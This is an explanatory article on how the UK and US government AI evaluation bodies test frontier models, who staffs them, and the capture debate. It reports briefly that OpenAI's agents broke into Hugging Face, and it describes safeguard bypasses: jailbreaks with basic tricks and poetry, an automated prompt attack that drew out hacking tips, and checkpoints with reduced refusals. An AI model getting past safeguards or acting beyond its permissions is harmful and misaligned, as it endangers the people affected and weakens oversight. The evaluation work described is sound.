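# Scarce expertise or ideological capture? How governments staff AI evaluation bodies

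## What do government AI evaluation bodies do, and what is the dispute over their staff?

A government AI evaluation body is a public unit that tests advanced AI models for dangerous capabilities, such as skill at breaking into computer networks or knowledge that would help someone make a biological weapon. It also looks for weaknesses in the safeguards that a model's maker adds to stop people from using those capabilities. These bodies usually have no power to regulate. They concentrate on frontier models, which are general-purpose models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Only a few companies, called AI laboratories, build them.

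The United Kingdom and the United States announced the first two evaluation bodies in November 2023. Less than a year later, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024), in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, counted seven jurisdictions with a roughly similar body. Testing models for danger had taken off only in late 2022 and early 2023, inside AI laboratories and a few nonprofit research organisations, and the new bodies recruited many of their first specialists from those places. Some critics say the bodies have been captured by the companies or by a movement with strong beliefs about AI. Defenders reply that hardly anyone else could have done the work.

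### Two bodies, several names

The British government announced a Foundation Model Taskforce in April 2023, renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and turned it into the AI Safety Institute that November. In February 2025 the institute became the AI Security Institute, keeping the abbreviation UK AISI. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology.

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute (US AISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal measurement agency within the Commerce Department. In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, at President Trump's direction, remade it as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It remained part of NIST, which described it as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research (NIST, 2025).

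By October 2026 it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The latest name presumably follows from a September 2026 executive order that directed federal agencies to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". According to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*, the order gives the new term the existing legal definition of artificial intelligence, so the name does not imply that the systems being tested surpass human beings.

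The British and American bodies agreed in April 2024 to test models jointly, share research and make it easier for experts to move between them, according to the AI Security Institute. They published joint tests of an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model before the end of that year.

### One model, from access to report

The testing of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, shows how these bodies work. Testing starts when the developer grants access, which is voluntary in both countries. According to the system card, the safety document published with the model, each body received two checkpoints, or saved copies of the model. One closely matched the version customers would get, and OpenAI had made the other less likely to refuse dangerous requests. Testers want the second copy because a model that refuses to attack a computer may still be able to do it, and someone may later find a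 way past the refusal. CAISI's cyber specialists used the first copy and turned to the second when the first refused.

UK AISI tested GPT-5.5's capabilities with a set of narrow cyber tasks, each of which isolates one skill. On the expert-level tasks, the model's success rate was 90.5 percent with five attempts at each task and 66.7 percent with one. Its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 71.4 and 52.4 percent. The margins of error were wide (about 13 points on the 90.5 percent figure and 20 on the 71.4). UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model overall on the narrow tasks, but added that the model's lead was within the margin of error.

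UK AISI also tested GPT-5.5 on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps, which UK AISI estimated would take a human expert 20 hours. GPT-5.5 completed it in one of ten attempts. GPT-5.4 had never completed it, and the best result by any model was three out of ten. GPT-5.5 failed on a separate range that simulates an industrial control system.

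UK AISI concluded from one success in ten attempts that the model might be able to attack a small, poorly defended company network by itself once it had got inside. It also noted that its ranges lack many of the defences that real networks have. The scores depended on how many tokens (fragments of text) the model could process. UK AISI allowed up to 100 million per attempt on the ranges, and performance was still rising at that limit.

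CAISI also tested GPT-5.5's cyber skills. Its specialists probed the model by hand and found a marginal gain over an earlier OpenAI coding model. CAISI then worked with other parts of the US government to examine whether GPT-5.5 could help biology experts in hypothetical scenarios relevant to national security. It saw no broad increase over a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI had built to answer without refusing.

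This work takes a good deal of judgement. Somebody has to choose the tasks, decide how long the model may run, pick the older model for comparison and judge what success on an undefended network implies for a defended one. Evaluators often want to measure "uplift", which FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* explains as the help a model gives people beyond what they already know. The benchmark in that article, a chemistry test that Scale AI developed under a partnership with the US unit, has 600 questions that experts selected and evaluators with doctoral-level training reviewed. As late as November 2026, the unit was asking for public comment on NIST's draft *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), which is about how to measure uplift well. The tester's background matters in large part because the methods are still unsettled.

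UK AISI tests models' safeguards as well as their capabilities. It found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, and OpenAI revised them. UK AISI could not check the final version because the copy OpenAI then supplied had a configuration fault.

The last step is reporting the results. OpenAI summarised the findings of both bodies in its system card, and UK AISI published its own account of the cyber results. Other parts of government can then act on what the testers learned. UK AISI says that it tracks cyber capability to help governments prepare, and that organisations such as the National Cyber Security Centre write the advice for businesses.

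### Advice without a veto

OpenAI, rather than either government, decided whether GPT-5.5 could go on sale. It rated the model's cyber capability "High" but below "Critical" on its own scale, and an internal OpenAI group found the cyber safeguards sufficient.

The founders designed these bodies without regulatory power. The UK government's founding paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that the institute is not a regulator, will not designate any system as "safe" and takes no responsibility for release decisions. According to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page, the US unit works through voluntary agreements with developers and helps industry write voluntary standards. Araujo and colleagues think the lack of regulatory power spared the early bodies some bureaucracy and political friction. They also suspect that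 government status helps the bodies negotiate access, since governments may later compel companies that refuse.

If an evaluation body does not issue licences, any improper influence on its work would appear in what it chooses to test, how it designs the tests, and how it words and times its reports, rather than in licences granted too easily.

The UK and US agendas differ. In 2023 the UK government listed four areas for early testing: capabilities that criminals or weapon-makers could use, effects on society such as bias and manipulation, the strength of safeguards, and loss of control, where people can no longer effectively constrain what a system does. NIST directs the US unit towards "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and does not name loss of control among them. The US unit must also assess foreign rivals' systems and represent US interests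 against foreign rules that the US government considers burdensome.

### Effective altruism, longtermism and the AI safety community

Much of the dispute over staff concerns effective altruism, a movement older than either body that tries to find and fund the most effective ways to do good. Its adherents compare causes by how much a given sum of money or a given career would achieve in each, and they have supported both malaria prevention and work on pandemics. The movement was also a large early funder of AI safety work.

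Longtermism is the moral view that protecting humanity's long-term future is a main priority. The usual argument is that far more people may live in the future than are alive now, so an event that ended humanity, or left it permanently worse off, would be a far greater loss than a disaster from which it recovered. Effective altruists need not be longtermists, and many care mostly about poverty and disease today. Someone can also fear an AI catastrophe within their own lifetime without having any particular view about distant generations.

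The AI safety community is a loose group of researchers, nonprofits and funders who try to prevent advanced AI from doing severe harm, through misuse or because its operators lose control of it. Some are effective altruists, some have only taken a grant from one, and some want nothing to do with the movement.

AI laboratories and safety nonprofits have different interests. A laboratory earns money when people use its models, whereas a safety nonprofit has no model to sell, and part of the safety community wants the laboratories to slow down. But the two share work and people. Laboratories employ their own safety researchers and also work with outside testers. Besides the two governments, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 lists testers such as SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on catastrophic biological risks, and Apollo Research, which looked for deception and sabotage. A safety researcher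 who moves from a laboratory to a government body may therefore belong to both groups, and it is impossible to tell from a job title which group shaped that person's judgement.

### Who might have captured what

Capture is a public body's lasting shift away from the public interest towards the interest of a group it oversees or depends on. A single lenient report is not enough to show capture, and neither is a list of staff members' former employers, because neither shows a lasting shift. In ideological capture, the group's beliefs direct what the body studies and concludes. The charge is hard to test because there may be no payment to trace, and the people involved may sincerely believe, perhaps correctly, that they are serving the public.

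The most familiar concern is capture by the AI laboratories. An evaluation body needs them for access to unreleased models, and a tester may own shares in a former employer or hope to work for a laboratory later. On its website, the AI Security Institute describes its privileged access to companies' development approaches as an asset, and the access clearly helps with testing. Araujo and colleagues describe the relationship as productively close and warn that it might affect impartiality, though they think government bodies probably run less risk of capture than bodies led by industry. Capture by laboratories would presumably lead to mild findings, or to findings that come too late to cause embarrassment.

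The fear about the movement is that its members will be too alarmed. People who joined the field because they dread a catastrophe may choose to test for catastrophe, interpret ambiguous results as signs of danger and leave everyday harms to someone else. Araujo and colleagues report that some analysts have complained that the early bodies specialise too much and may neglect fairness and bias, as well as innovation and national competitiveness. That complaint is about the agenda and does not show that anyone's beliefs produced it. The founding paper that ministers presented to Parliament already included loss of control, so a UK AISI researcher who studies it is carrying out the mandate. A critic of the movement would still want to know who persuaded the ministers.

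Elected politicians belong on the list too, but they differ from the others because directing public bodies is part of their job. A minister who tells an evaluation body to put cyberattacks first is exercising ordinary democratic control. The worry begins when political leaders also influence the findings or decide what the public may read. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reports that critics fear such interference at the US unit, after former officials said its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The same critics fear that the unit might soften its findings in deference to the technology industry, in which case political control would also benefit the laboratories.

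A single appointment can raise all of these concerns. Jade Leung, UK AISI's chief technology officer, used to lead the governance team at OpenAI, whose models UK AISI tests. She is also the Prime Minister's adviser on AI. People worried about laboratories will notice her OpenAI job, those worried about political control will notice her advisory role, and critics of the AI safety movement will notice her field, because the movement has long been concerned with the governance of advanced AI. But a government would look for the same record if it wanted someone who understood how a laboratory makes decisions and could explain them to a prime minister. Her record doesn't establish what she believes, and it contains no evidence that she has distorted a finding.

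The findings alone do not settle the dispute either. UK AISI judged GPT-5.5 the strongest model it had tested on narrow cyber tasks. OpenAI could welcome that verdict as advertising, people who expect a catastrophe could take it as confirmation, and a minister could use it to defend the institute's budget. The verdict could also be correct. It remains unclear what evidence would show that a shared background has biased the work when nearly everyone who can do the work has that background.

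## How scarce were the skills, and where did the first staff come from?

Defenders of the evaluation bodies argue that in 2023 hardly anyone outside the AI laboratories and a handful of safety nonprofits could test a frontier model. That was nearly true for part of the work, but other parts relied on skills that people in computer security, medicine and psychology had used for decades. The main shortage was of people who combined one of these skills with hands-on experience of large language models, the text-generating systems that the bodies mostly test.

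### Five skills

The laboratories came closest to a monopoly in elicitation, the skill of getting a model to perform as well as it can. A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because the tester used it badly. In the second case, someone more skilled could still get dangerous help from it. So testers vary their instructions, allow many attempts and give the model tools such as a command line. They also write a scaffold, software that feeds the result of each action back to the model so it can continue a long task. Developers call a model set up this way an agent.

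People learned elicitation by working with strong models, and in 2023 the companies had both the models and the computing power to run them. ARC Evals, a nonprofit that later became METR, was an exception. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), UK AISI's predecessor, noted in its first progress report that ARC Evals had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to test, before release, whether their models could copy themselves and adapt without human help.

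Government testers caught up quickly. By May 2024 UK AISI had an agent among the top three on GAIA, a public benchmark for AI assistants, according to the AI Security Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024). That is one benchmark, and the institute chose to mention it, but the team was less than a year old. By the end of 2025 its staff had studied more than 30 frontier systems, according to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, and people can now learn elicitation while working in government.

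Building test environments for agents is mostly software engineering. A cyber range, for example, has to behave the same way on every run and offer no shortcut to the answer. Security trainers had long built ranges for people to practise on, but few had any reason to adapt one to a language model. The taskforce turned to Trail of Bits, a cybersecurity firm, for help with the cyber risks of frontier models. Heidy Khlaaf, who led the firm's work, had previously led the safety evaluation of Codex, a code-writing model, at OpenAI.

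This skill has since spread. In 2024 UK AISI released Inspect, free software that anyone can use to practise building and running model tests. The institute has also recruited engineers for its core technology team at every level from junior upwards, according to the AI Security Institute's *Software Engineer* advert.

Attacking safeguards can be easy or very hard, depending on the model. Rumman Chowdhury, a specialist in the social harms of AI, helped run a large public event at the 2023 DEF CON hacker conference where visitors tried to make models misbehave. In April 2024, UK AISI found that even basic tricks got past the safeguards of the models it tested. Academics in Italy later got bomb-related instructions out of a model with poetry, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

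The best-defended models take more work to break. UK AISI's testers have used a custom algorithm that sends a chatbot thousands of prompts, and they needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. Xander Davies, the 25-year-old who leads these testers, studied at Harvard and then joined UK AISI instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. His career suggests a good young computer scientist can learn the work without first spending years at a laboratory.

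In a typical human-uplift trial, researchers randomly assign volunteers to do a task with or without the model, then compare how well the two groups perform. Medical researchers and experimental psychologists have run trials like this for generations. In biology, the researchers also need someone who can choose a task that resembles a step towards a weapon but isn't dangerous itself, and biodefence specialists are better placed to do that than most AI researchers.

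The taskforce also looked outside the laboratories for this work. According to Vigilance Security Magazine, in 2023 it contracted the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific and two AI companies, Faculty and Advai, to study how AI improves people's abilities in specialised fields and where safeguards fall short. In 2024 the institute hired Chris Summerfield, an Oxford professor of cognitive neuroscience, to lead its research on AI's effects on society. The following year it published a study in which chatbots shifted people's political opinions. Many of the people who could work out how best to measure AI's effect on people's abilities have never worked at an AI company.

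Statistical skill was never scarce. Evaluators need it because frontier testing often produces small samples. GPT-5.5 completed UK AISI's simulated corporate network once in ten attempts. If the attempts were independent, a standard 95 percent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 0.3 to 45 percent. Any trained statistician could have calculated that in 2023, and NIST, as a measurement agency, has long employed people who do such work. UK AISI also advertised a post studying unintended model behaviour, *Research Scientist CAST Propensity*. According to a job board's summary, the ideal candidate had more than three years of quantitative research and strong programming skills, as many social scientists do.

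The defenders' claim of scarcity is therefore well supported for elicitation in 2023, and fairly well supported for agent environments and the harder attacks on safeguards. It does not extend to uplift trials or statistics.

### The taskforce's first year

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who later sold a stake in Anthropic, became the taskforce's chair in June 2023. Its parent department then had roughly 1,500 civil servants and one frontier AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who had paused his doctorate to join in April. Eleven weeks after Hogarth arrived, the taskforce claimed more than 50 years of combined experience "at the frontier of AI". Some of its researchers had worked at Microsoft or Google's laboratory DeepMind. Others came from two AI safety nonprofits, the Center for AI Safety and Redwood Research, or from the Center for Human-Compatible AI, a university centre with a similar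 focus. The taskforce did not say how many came from each.

By the end of October its total experience had reached 150 years. In February 2024, Hogarth (2024) reported in *AI Safety Institute* that the total was 168 years and that there were 23 technical researchers. If the two figures cover the same people, they averaged about seven years each. Language models powerful enough to be worth testing for danger had existed for only three or four years, so much of this experience must have been in other kinds of machine learning.

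Hogarth called the total the institute's core performance measure. It counted a year at DeepMind but presumably not a year spent running clinical trials or defending hospital networks. Measuring progress this way gives an organisation a reason to prefer people from laboratories and safety research groups, even for jobs that others could do. Some of the similarity among the early staff may therefore have come from how the taskforce defined expertise.

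Personal networks probably reinforced the pattern. Hogarth learned on a trip to the San Francisco Bay Area that AI researchers had, without the taskforce's knowledge, been urging people in their networks to join it. Such referrals help find good candidates quickly and with little effort, but they tend to produce recruits who resemble the people recommending them.

The senior appointments came from universities as well as companies. Yarin Gal, the first research director, kept his post at Oxford. David Krueger, a Cambridge researcher on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems do what people intend), helped plan the early research. In October 2023 the taskforce announced the appointments of Jade Leung from OpenAI and Chowdhury, who had led a team on machine-learning ethics at Twitter. Geoffrey Irving, who had led safety teams at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, followed in early 2024, along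 with Summerfield, who had collaborated with DeepMind since it was a small start-up.

Not all of them stayed. By February 2024 Krueger was returning to academia and advocacy, and Chowdhury and the institute had agreed to find other ways to work together, partly, Hogarth said, because of her other projects. Chowdhury was the senior recruit most closely associated with everyday social harms. The institute gave Summerfield responsibility for societal impacts in the same month, so her departure doesn't show that it had lost interest in the subject.

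The partner organisations were more varied than the staff. Of the eleven the taskforce had signed up by October 2023, four were AI safety groups: ARC Evals, Redwood Research, the Center for AI Safety and Apollo Research. The others included Trail of Bits, Gryphon Scientific and the policy research organisation RAND. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that develops ways for the public to help govern technology, seconded its two co-founders to work on social evaluations. By February 2024 the network had grown to more than 20 partners. The taskforce could evidently find expertise in biology and cybersecurity outside the safety community, but it tended to bring that expertise in through partnerships, while people with machine-learning backgrounds held the senior research posts.

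### Pay and the people who accept it

In its second progress report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) said its hardest challenge was persuading leading AI researchers to join the government. Salaries in machine learning had soared, and the best-known laboratories also offered prestige and the chance to learn. "We can't compete on compensation, but we can compete on mission," it wrote. The Taskforce was describing difficulty in recruiting able people, most of whom had better-paid work elsewhere, rather than a shortage of them.

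UK AISI has gone well beyond ordinary civil service pay to attract technical staff. Most offers for technical posts fall between £65,000 and £145,000, according to its *Misuse Red Team* advert of September 2026. At the top level, the base salary is £74,605, and a "technical allowance" of £70,395 nearly doubles it. The institute placed the job outside the government's usual pay framework for digital specialists because of the expertise the job required.

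The New York Times reports that staff below the senior leadership can earn no more than £145,000 (about $195,000), and that many gave up multimillion-dollar packages at AI companies to join the institute. A $2 million package would be about ten times that ceiling. The newspaper does not say how many people gave up such packages, and a recent graduate is unlikely to have had an offer of that size. The institute pays well compared with other publicly funded research jobs. In June 2026, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, offered £45,505 to £51,465 for a post in its Offensive Security Unit, which is part of a government AI security programme.

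A university researcher might therefore get a pay rise by joining UK AISI, whereas a senior laboratory researcher would take a very large pay cut. People who accept such a cut usually have another reason to join. Some staff described their time at the institute to The New York Times as a government "tour of duty", and others may expect the job to help their careers later. But an employer that competes on mission will attract people who already believe in the mission, which links the scarcity of skills to the worry about ideology. The government's pay limits probably made its testers more alike in their beliefs than the work required.

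In *Why I joined AISI*, Irving gives two main reasons for his decision. He thought that AI safety research was progressing too slowly compared with AI itself, and that every existing technical approach had important milestones to pass before anyone could rely on it with confidence. In his view, market forces were pushing laboratories towards speed, even though most of their leaders and employees meant well. He thought governments could help by publicising the risks and making it easier for companies to coordinate on caution.

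His other reason was that he expected to have more influence at the institute than on a laboratory's safety team. He thought technical work close to policy was badly short of people, especially senior ones. He consulted many people about the choice, and all but one agreed. He also felt relieved to leave. Safety research inside a laboratory can speed up AI development as well as make it safer. He often thought the arguments for doing it were correct, but he was uneasy living with them.

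Irving's account fits poorly with the idea that former laboratory staff come to protect their old employers. It gives more support to the worry about their beliefs, since he arrived with a settled view that AI was moving fast relative to safety. That view might be right, and it might be why an outstanding researcher was willing to work for the government. He was also writing a recruitment post, so he had reason to make the institute sound attractive.

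### The staff in 2026

UK AISI now has more than 100 technical staff, with experience in companies, universities and nonprofits, according to the AI Security Institute's *About* page. The New York Times puts the total workforce at roughly 100 and adds that some came from British intelligence agencies. The two figures are slightly inconsistent, and neither source breaks them down by previous employer. Without that information, an outsider cannot tell what share came from laboratories or safety nonprofits, and a critic who relies on a few famous names may get the proportions wrong.

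The institute's leaders in mid-2026 had varied backgrounds. Adam Beaumont, the interim director, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals-intelligence agency. Irving was chief scientist, Summerfield was a research director and Leung was chief technology officer. The leadership has since largely changed. Leung stepped back from her full-time post and her job as the Prime Minister's adviser at the end of September, for personal reasons, and became vice-chair (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). By late November the AI Security Institute's *Careers* page described Irving as a former chief scientist and Gal as a former research director. By then the institute's directors were Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, who signed a *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026).

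### The United States, Japan and the European Union

The US body started much smaller. Araujo and colleagues put it at around a dozen staff and $10 million in 2024, and The New York Times gives about the same budget for 2026. UK AISI has £66 million a year, almost nine times as much at the exchange rate the newspaper used. A dozen people would struggle to cover all five skills across cyberattacks, biology and chemistry, but the US body could draw on its parent agency's expertise in measurement, and it worked with other parts of the government when it tested GPT-5.5. It therefore needs fewer recruits from laboratories, although someone in the core team still has to understand frontier models. Its leaders need not come from laboratories either. SC Media's *Head of federal AI testing lab resigns after three months* notes that Chris Fall, who resigned as director in 2026 after three months, had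 held posts at the Department of Energy and the White House science office.

Governments elsewhere started from different institutions. Japan set up its institute in February 2024 under its Council for Science, Technology and Innovation. Singapore gave the role to an existing body, the Digital Trust Centre. The European Union's AI Office, which received €46.5 million to get started, has an AI safety unit but also regulates the AI market across the union, so it presumably needs lawyers and enforcement staff as well as testers.

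These bodies could disprove the scarcity claim by testing frontier models well with people from other backgrounds, but their mandates and budgets are not enough to show that they have. Araujo and colleagues could not establish how much money Japan's institute had, or whether Singapore's centre had become a comparable body. A fair comparison would need to show where each body found its testers and how their results compared with British or American results on the same model. A government that borrowed its testers from technology companies would also replace a possible dependence on the safety community with a more direct dependence on industry.

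### How far has the shortage eased?

Hundreds of people had applied for technical posts at the taskforce by the time it announced its advisory board in 2023, according to BusinessCloud, though not all of them could necessarily have done the work. The following February, the institute had 23 technical researchers but was still looking for a head of engineering, senior research scientists and leaders for its cyber and safeguards teams. Cybersecurity is a large profession, so either few of its members also knew language models, or the salary did not attract those who did. A fast-growing organisation will always have some vacancies, though, so a list of open posts is weak evidence of a shortage.

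The pace of hiring suggests that recruiting was hard but possible. In February 2024 the institute aimed to have 50 to 60 technical staff by the end of the year, and by May it had just over 30. It opened a San Francisco office partly to reach more candidates. It can also hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs, while its other staff must meet the civil service's nationality rules. The government apparently did not expect to find enough testers among people who meet those rules.

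The AI Safety Institute also made exceptions to its hiring procedures. In 2024 it advertised a post at £85,000 to £135,000 as a loan or secondment lasting 12 to 24 months, and classed the appointment as "not fair and open", the civil service's label for posts filled outside its usual open competition. A new organisation in a hurry may have good reasons to hire this way, but without a full competition nobody learns who else could have done the job.

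By 2026 the institute's own requirements suggested that people without laboratory experience could do the work. For the safeguards post advertised that September, it wanted research experience with large language models, publications in leading journals or conferences and the ability to write clean research code. The post was open to junior applicants. Work on AI alignment and experience of attacking "any kind of system" were optional, and the institute described the whole list as examples of useful expertise. A recent doctoral graduate in machine learning could meet these requirements without having worked at a laboratory or belonged to the safety community. For a cyber research post, the institute looked for people active in the cybersecurity community, according to Tech Nation's *Cyber Security researcher* listing.

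In late November 2026 the institute's careers page listed no open technical posts. The teams could have been full, but hiring could also have been paused or the page faulty. The institute's growth from one researcher to more than 100 in three years is better evidence that the shortage has eased. Some of those people also learned the work inside government, so the next body that needs testers has more people to recruit from.

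Very experienced researchers are still hard to get. Josh Engels, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, turned down offers from Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026 and joined METR instead, according to The Indian Express' *‘We need more time’* (2026). He said he moved because he thought the stakes were so high. When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face that July, METR and Redwood Research investigated independently, analysing more than 1,300 records of what the agents had done and reasoned. The taskforce had turned to the same two nonprofits in 2023, when METR was still called ARC Evals. A government that wants people at this level is still recruiting from a small group, many of whom, like Engels, choose their jobs because of what they believe about AI.

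## Who says the bodies were captured, and on what evidence?

Critics with very different politics have accused the evaluation bodies, or the policy circles around them, of capture. Some advocates of rapid AI development say that a movement preoccupied with catastrophe gained official authority. Campaigners and scholars concerned with AI ethics say that speculative dangers drew attention away from harms people already suffer. Critics of the technology industry say that the laboratories gained influence over the officials who examine their products. These three groups disagree about who did the capturing, but they often point to the same people and grants.

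The accusers' evidence varies in strength. Membership of a group is the easiest to show, for example that an official once worked for a laboratory or took money from a movement's funder. Showing that the official shares the group's beliefs takes more, such as public statements. It is harder still to show that the group changed what a public body studies. The most damaging evidence would be proof that someone had distorted a finding. The best-known accusations mostly establish membership or belief. A few offer some evidence of influence on priorities, and none identifies a distorted finding.

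### A movement with official authority

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, has been the most prominent critic on the innovation side. In November 2025 he argued on X that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured the American public's distrust of AI (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of technology culture who has mapped hundreds of groups seeking strict regulation of advanced AI or a halt to its development. By her count, a small circle of donors linked to effective altruism has put more than $1 billion into work on existential risk from AI, roughly the risk that AI wipes out humanity. The largest donor by far was Open Philanthropy, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's grant-making organisation.

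Sacks also cited a poll in which 83 percent of respondents in China, but only 39 percent in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. He attributed the gap to "propaganda money", but countries' attitudes to technology can differ for many reasons. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs rather than extinction. If he is right, the donors have mostly failed to spread their own concern about extinction. Open Philanthropy replied that it supports nonpartisan work on AI's risks and also wants AI's benefits.

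Weiss-Blatt's map is decent evidence that a few donors paid for much of the field. It doesn't show that the donors coordinated the groups they funded. Sacks was talking about public opinion rather than government testers.

He came closer to the question of staffing in March 2026, when he endorsed the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen's claim that the Biden administration had tried to take control of AI, and wrote that its AI staff had gone to work for Anthropic as soon as the administration ended. The post drew nearly 60 million views, according to the conservative outlet MRC Free Speech America (2026). A move to Anthropic might be a reward for past favours, but it might equally reflect a shared outlook or the company's need for people who understand AI policy. Choosing between these explanations would require knowing what the officials did for Anthropic while they were still in government.

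In September 2024, Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to RAND, a policy research organisation, accusing it of an outsized role in drafting President Biden's executive order on AI (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The order, issued in October 2023, told NIST to develop safety standards. Cruz noted that RAND's chief executive, Jason Matheny, was one of five members of a trust that oversees Anthropic, and that Open Philanthropy had given RAND $16 million the year before for work on AI risk. He also cited a Politico report that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts, and noted that the order included all six recommendations a senior RAND official had made to Congress.

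If Cruz's account of the drafting is right, it is stronger evidence of influence on priorities than anything in Sacks's posts. A RAND spokesperson described the organisation's contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. A defender could add that governments often ask research organisations for drafts, and that the White House was free to reject them. Other parts of the letter are weaker. Cruz called Open Philanthropy the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI, but its money came from Moskovitz, and it funded research at those companies. He also presented the order as a plan to control speech, which has little to do with whether effective altruists shaped it.

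When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AISI in June 2025, he complained that officials had long imposed censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". The institute had no power to regulate anyone, and Lutnick cited no test or finding as an example in the remarks quoted in Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*.

Other Republicans valued its work. A month before the renaming, the House China Committee (2025) published a letter in which its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, and its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, urged Lutnick to expand the institute's role so that the government could better understand and predict China's progress in AI. Less than a year after the renaming, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the unit early access to their models, and Platformer described the resulting system as very similar to the one Democrats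 had run. Demand for the testing evidently did not depend on one movement's beliefs, although a politician can want the testing and still distrust the people who first did it.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, uses the economist Bruce Yandle's idea of "bootleggers and Baptists" to explain how sincere people might help an industry capture its regulators. In Yandle's example, Baptists support a ban on Sunday alcohol sales because they think drinking is wrong, and bootleggers support it because it closes their legal competitors for the day. The two groups need not cooperate for the Baptists to provide a respectable public reason for a law that makes the bootleggers richer.

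In R Street's version, AI safety advocates are the Baptists and the large AI companies are the bootleggers. The advocates persuade lawmakers that AI is dangerous, and the lawmakers write demanding rules. Large companies can afford to comply, while smaller ones struggle or never enter the market. R Street thinks the big companies have a reason to want this, because the lead in AI has passed between five or six firms and quality-adjusted prices have fallen about 80 percent since 2023. It calls many safety advocates undoubtedly sincere and says it would be unfair to accuse them of setting out to capture regulators.

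R Street is writing about regulation in general and does not discuss the evaluation bodies. These bodies write no binding rules, so they cannot raise a small company's costs in this way. They could still help the large companies if customers came to treat government testing as a seal of approval, or if a later law made testing compulsory. The UK government's refusal to designate any system as "safe" makes it less likely that customers will see testing that way.

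Another part of the argument fits the evaluation bodies better. R Street says that advocates who frequently meet officials can make some problems seem like proper subjects for policy and marginalize others, particularly in a new field that officials do not yet understand. This describes ideological capture quite well, and it can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. R Street explains how capture could happen but does not document a case of it. A policy that is right can also happen to suit a large company, and the theory alone is not enough to distinguish that from capture.

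### The harms that ethics critics say were displaced

AI-ethics critics agree with Sacks that the movement has too much money and influence, but most want more regulation of AI companies. The nonprofit AlgorithmWatch says in *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) that it takes long-term risks seriously but refuses to treat artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) as the only subject worth attention. It argues that longtermism and effective altruism have received outsized resources partly because they suit Silicon Valley's technological ambitions and politics.

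Private grants for work on extinction risk may not have displaced work on everyday harms, since a donor who fears extinction would not necessarily have spent the same money on discrimination in hiring. Displacement is more plausible inside a public body with a fixed budget, where a researcher who spends the year on biological weapons is not spending it on bias. Even there, defenders can point to UK AISI's research on societal effects. In the United States, everyday harms did not move to the top of the agenda when an administration hostile to effective altruism took over, so an interest in national security probably explains part of their neglect.

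The ethics critics' case also rests on who advised the people writing policy. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) describes an October 2023 Politico report that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. Three senators leading work on AI legislation each had a fellow, and the one in Senator Richard Blumenthal's office had come directly from OpenAI. Other fellows worked for the defence, homeland security and state departments. A 1970 law allows nonprofits to pay for these postings. Critics in the Politico report feared that the fellows would draw Congress towards long-term risks and away from more immediate rules that would constrain technology companies.

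Cruz's letter identifies the Horizon Institute for Public Service as the Open Philanthropy-funded body that places AI staff in agencies and think tanks. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* reports that Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has a stake. Horizon replied that the programme does not pursue particular policy goals or screen applicants for ideology. That answers the suggestion that it chooses people for their beliefs, but a programme can attract people with similar views without screening for them.

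As Lazzaro describes it, Politico's reporting establishes who paid the fellows and where they worked, but gives no example of a bill that a fellow changed. None of the fellows worked in an evaluation body, since the US AISI did not exist until the following month.

Lazzaro presents Open Philanthropy as part of Silicon Valley, trying to sway government from the inside, while Sacks describes it as funding a campaign against Silicon Valley's products. Its money came from a technology fortune, and it has funded both research at AI laboratories and work by people who want to restrain them. A past Open Philanthropy grant alone is therefore not enough to predict whether an official will be soft or hard on OpenAI.

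### The House Science Committee's warning

Politico found a funded fellow at the House Science Committee, among other places. Two months later, on 14 December 2023, the committee's Republican chairman, Frank Lucas, its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, and four colleagues from both parties sent NIST a sceptical letter about AI safety research. The fellow may have had no say in the letter, or may even have agreed with it, but having a funded adviser evidently did not stop the committee from criticising the field.

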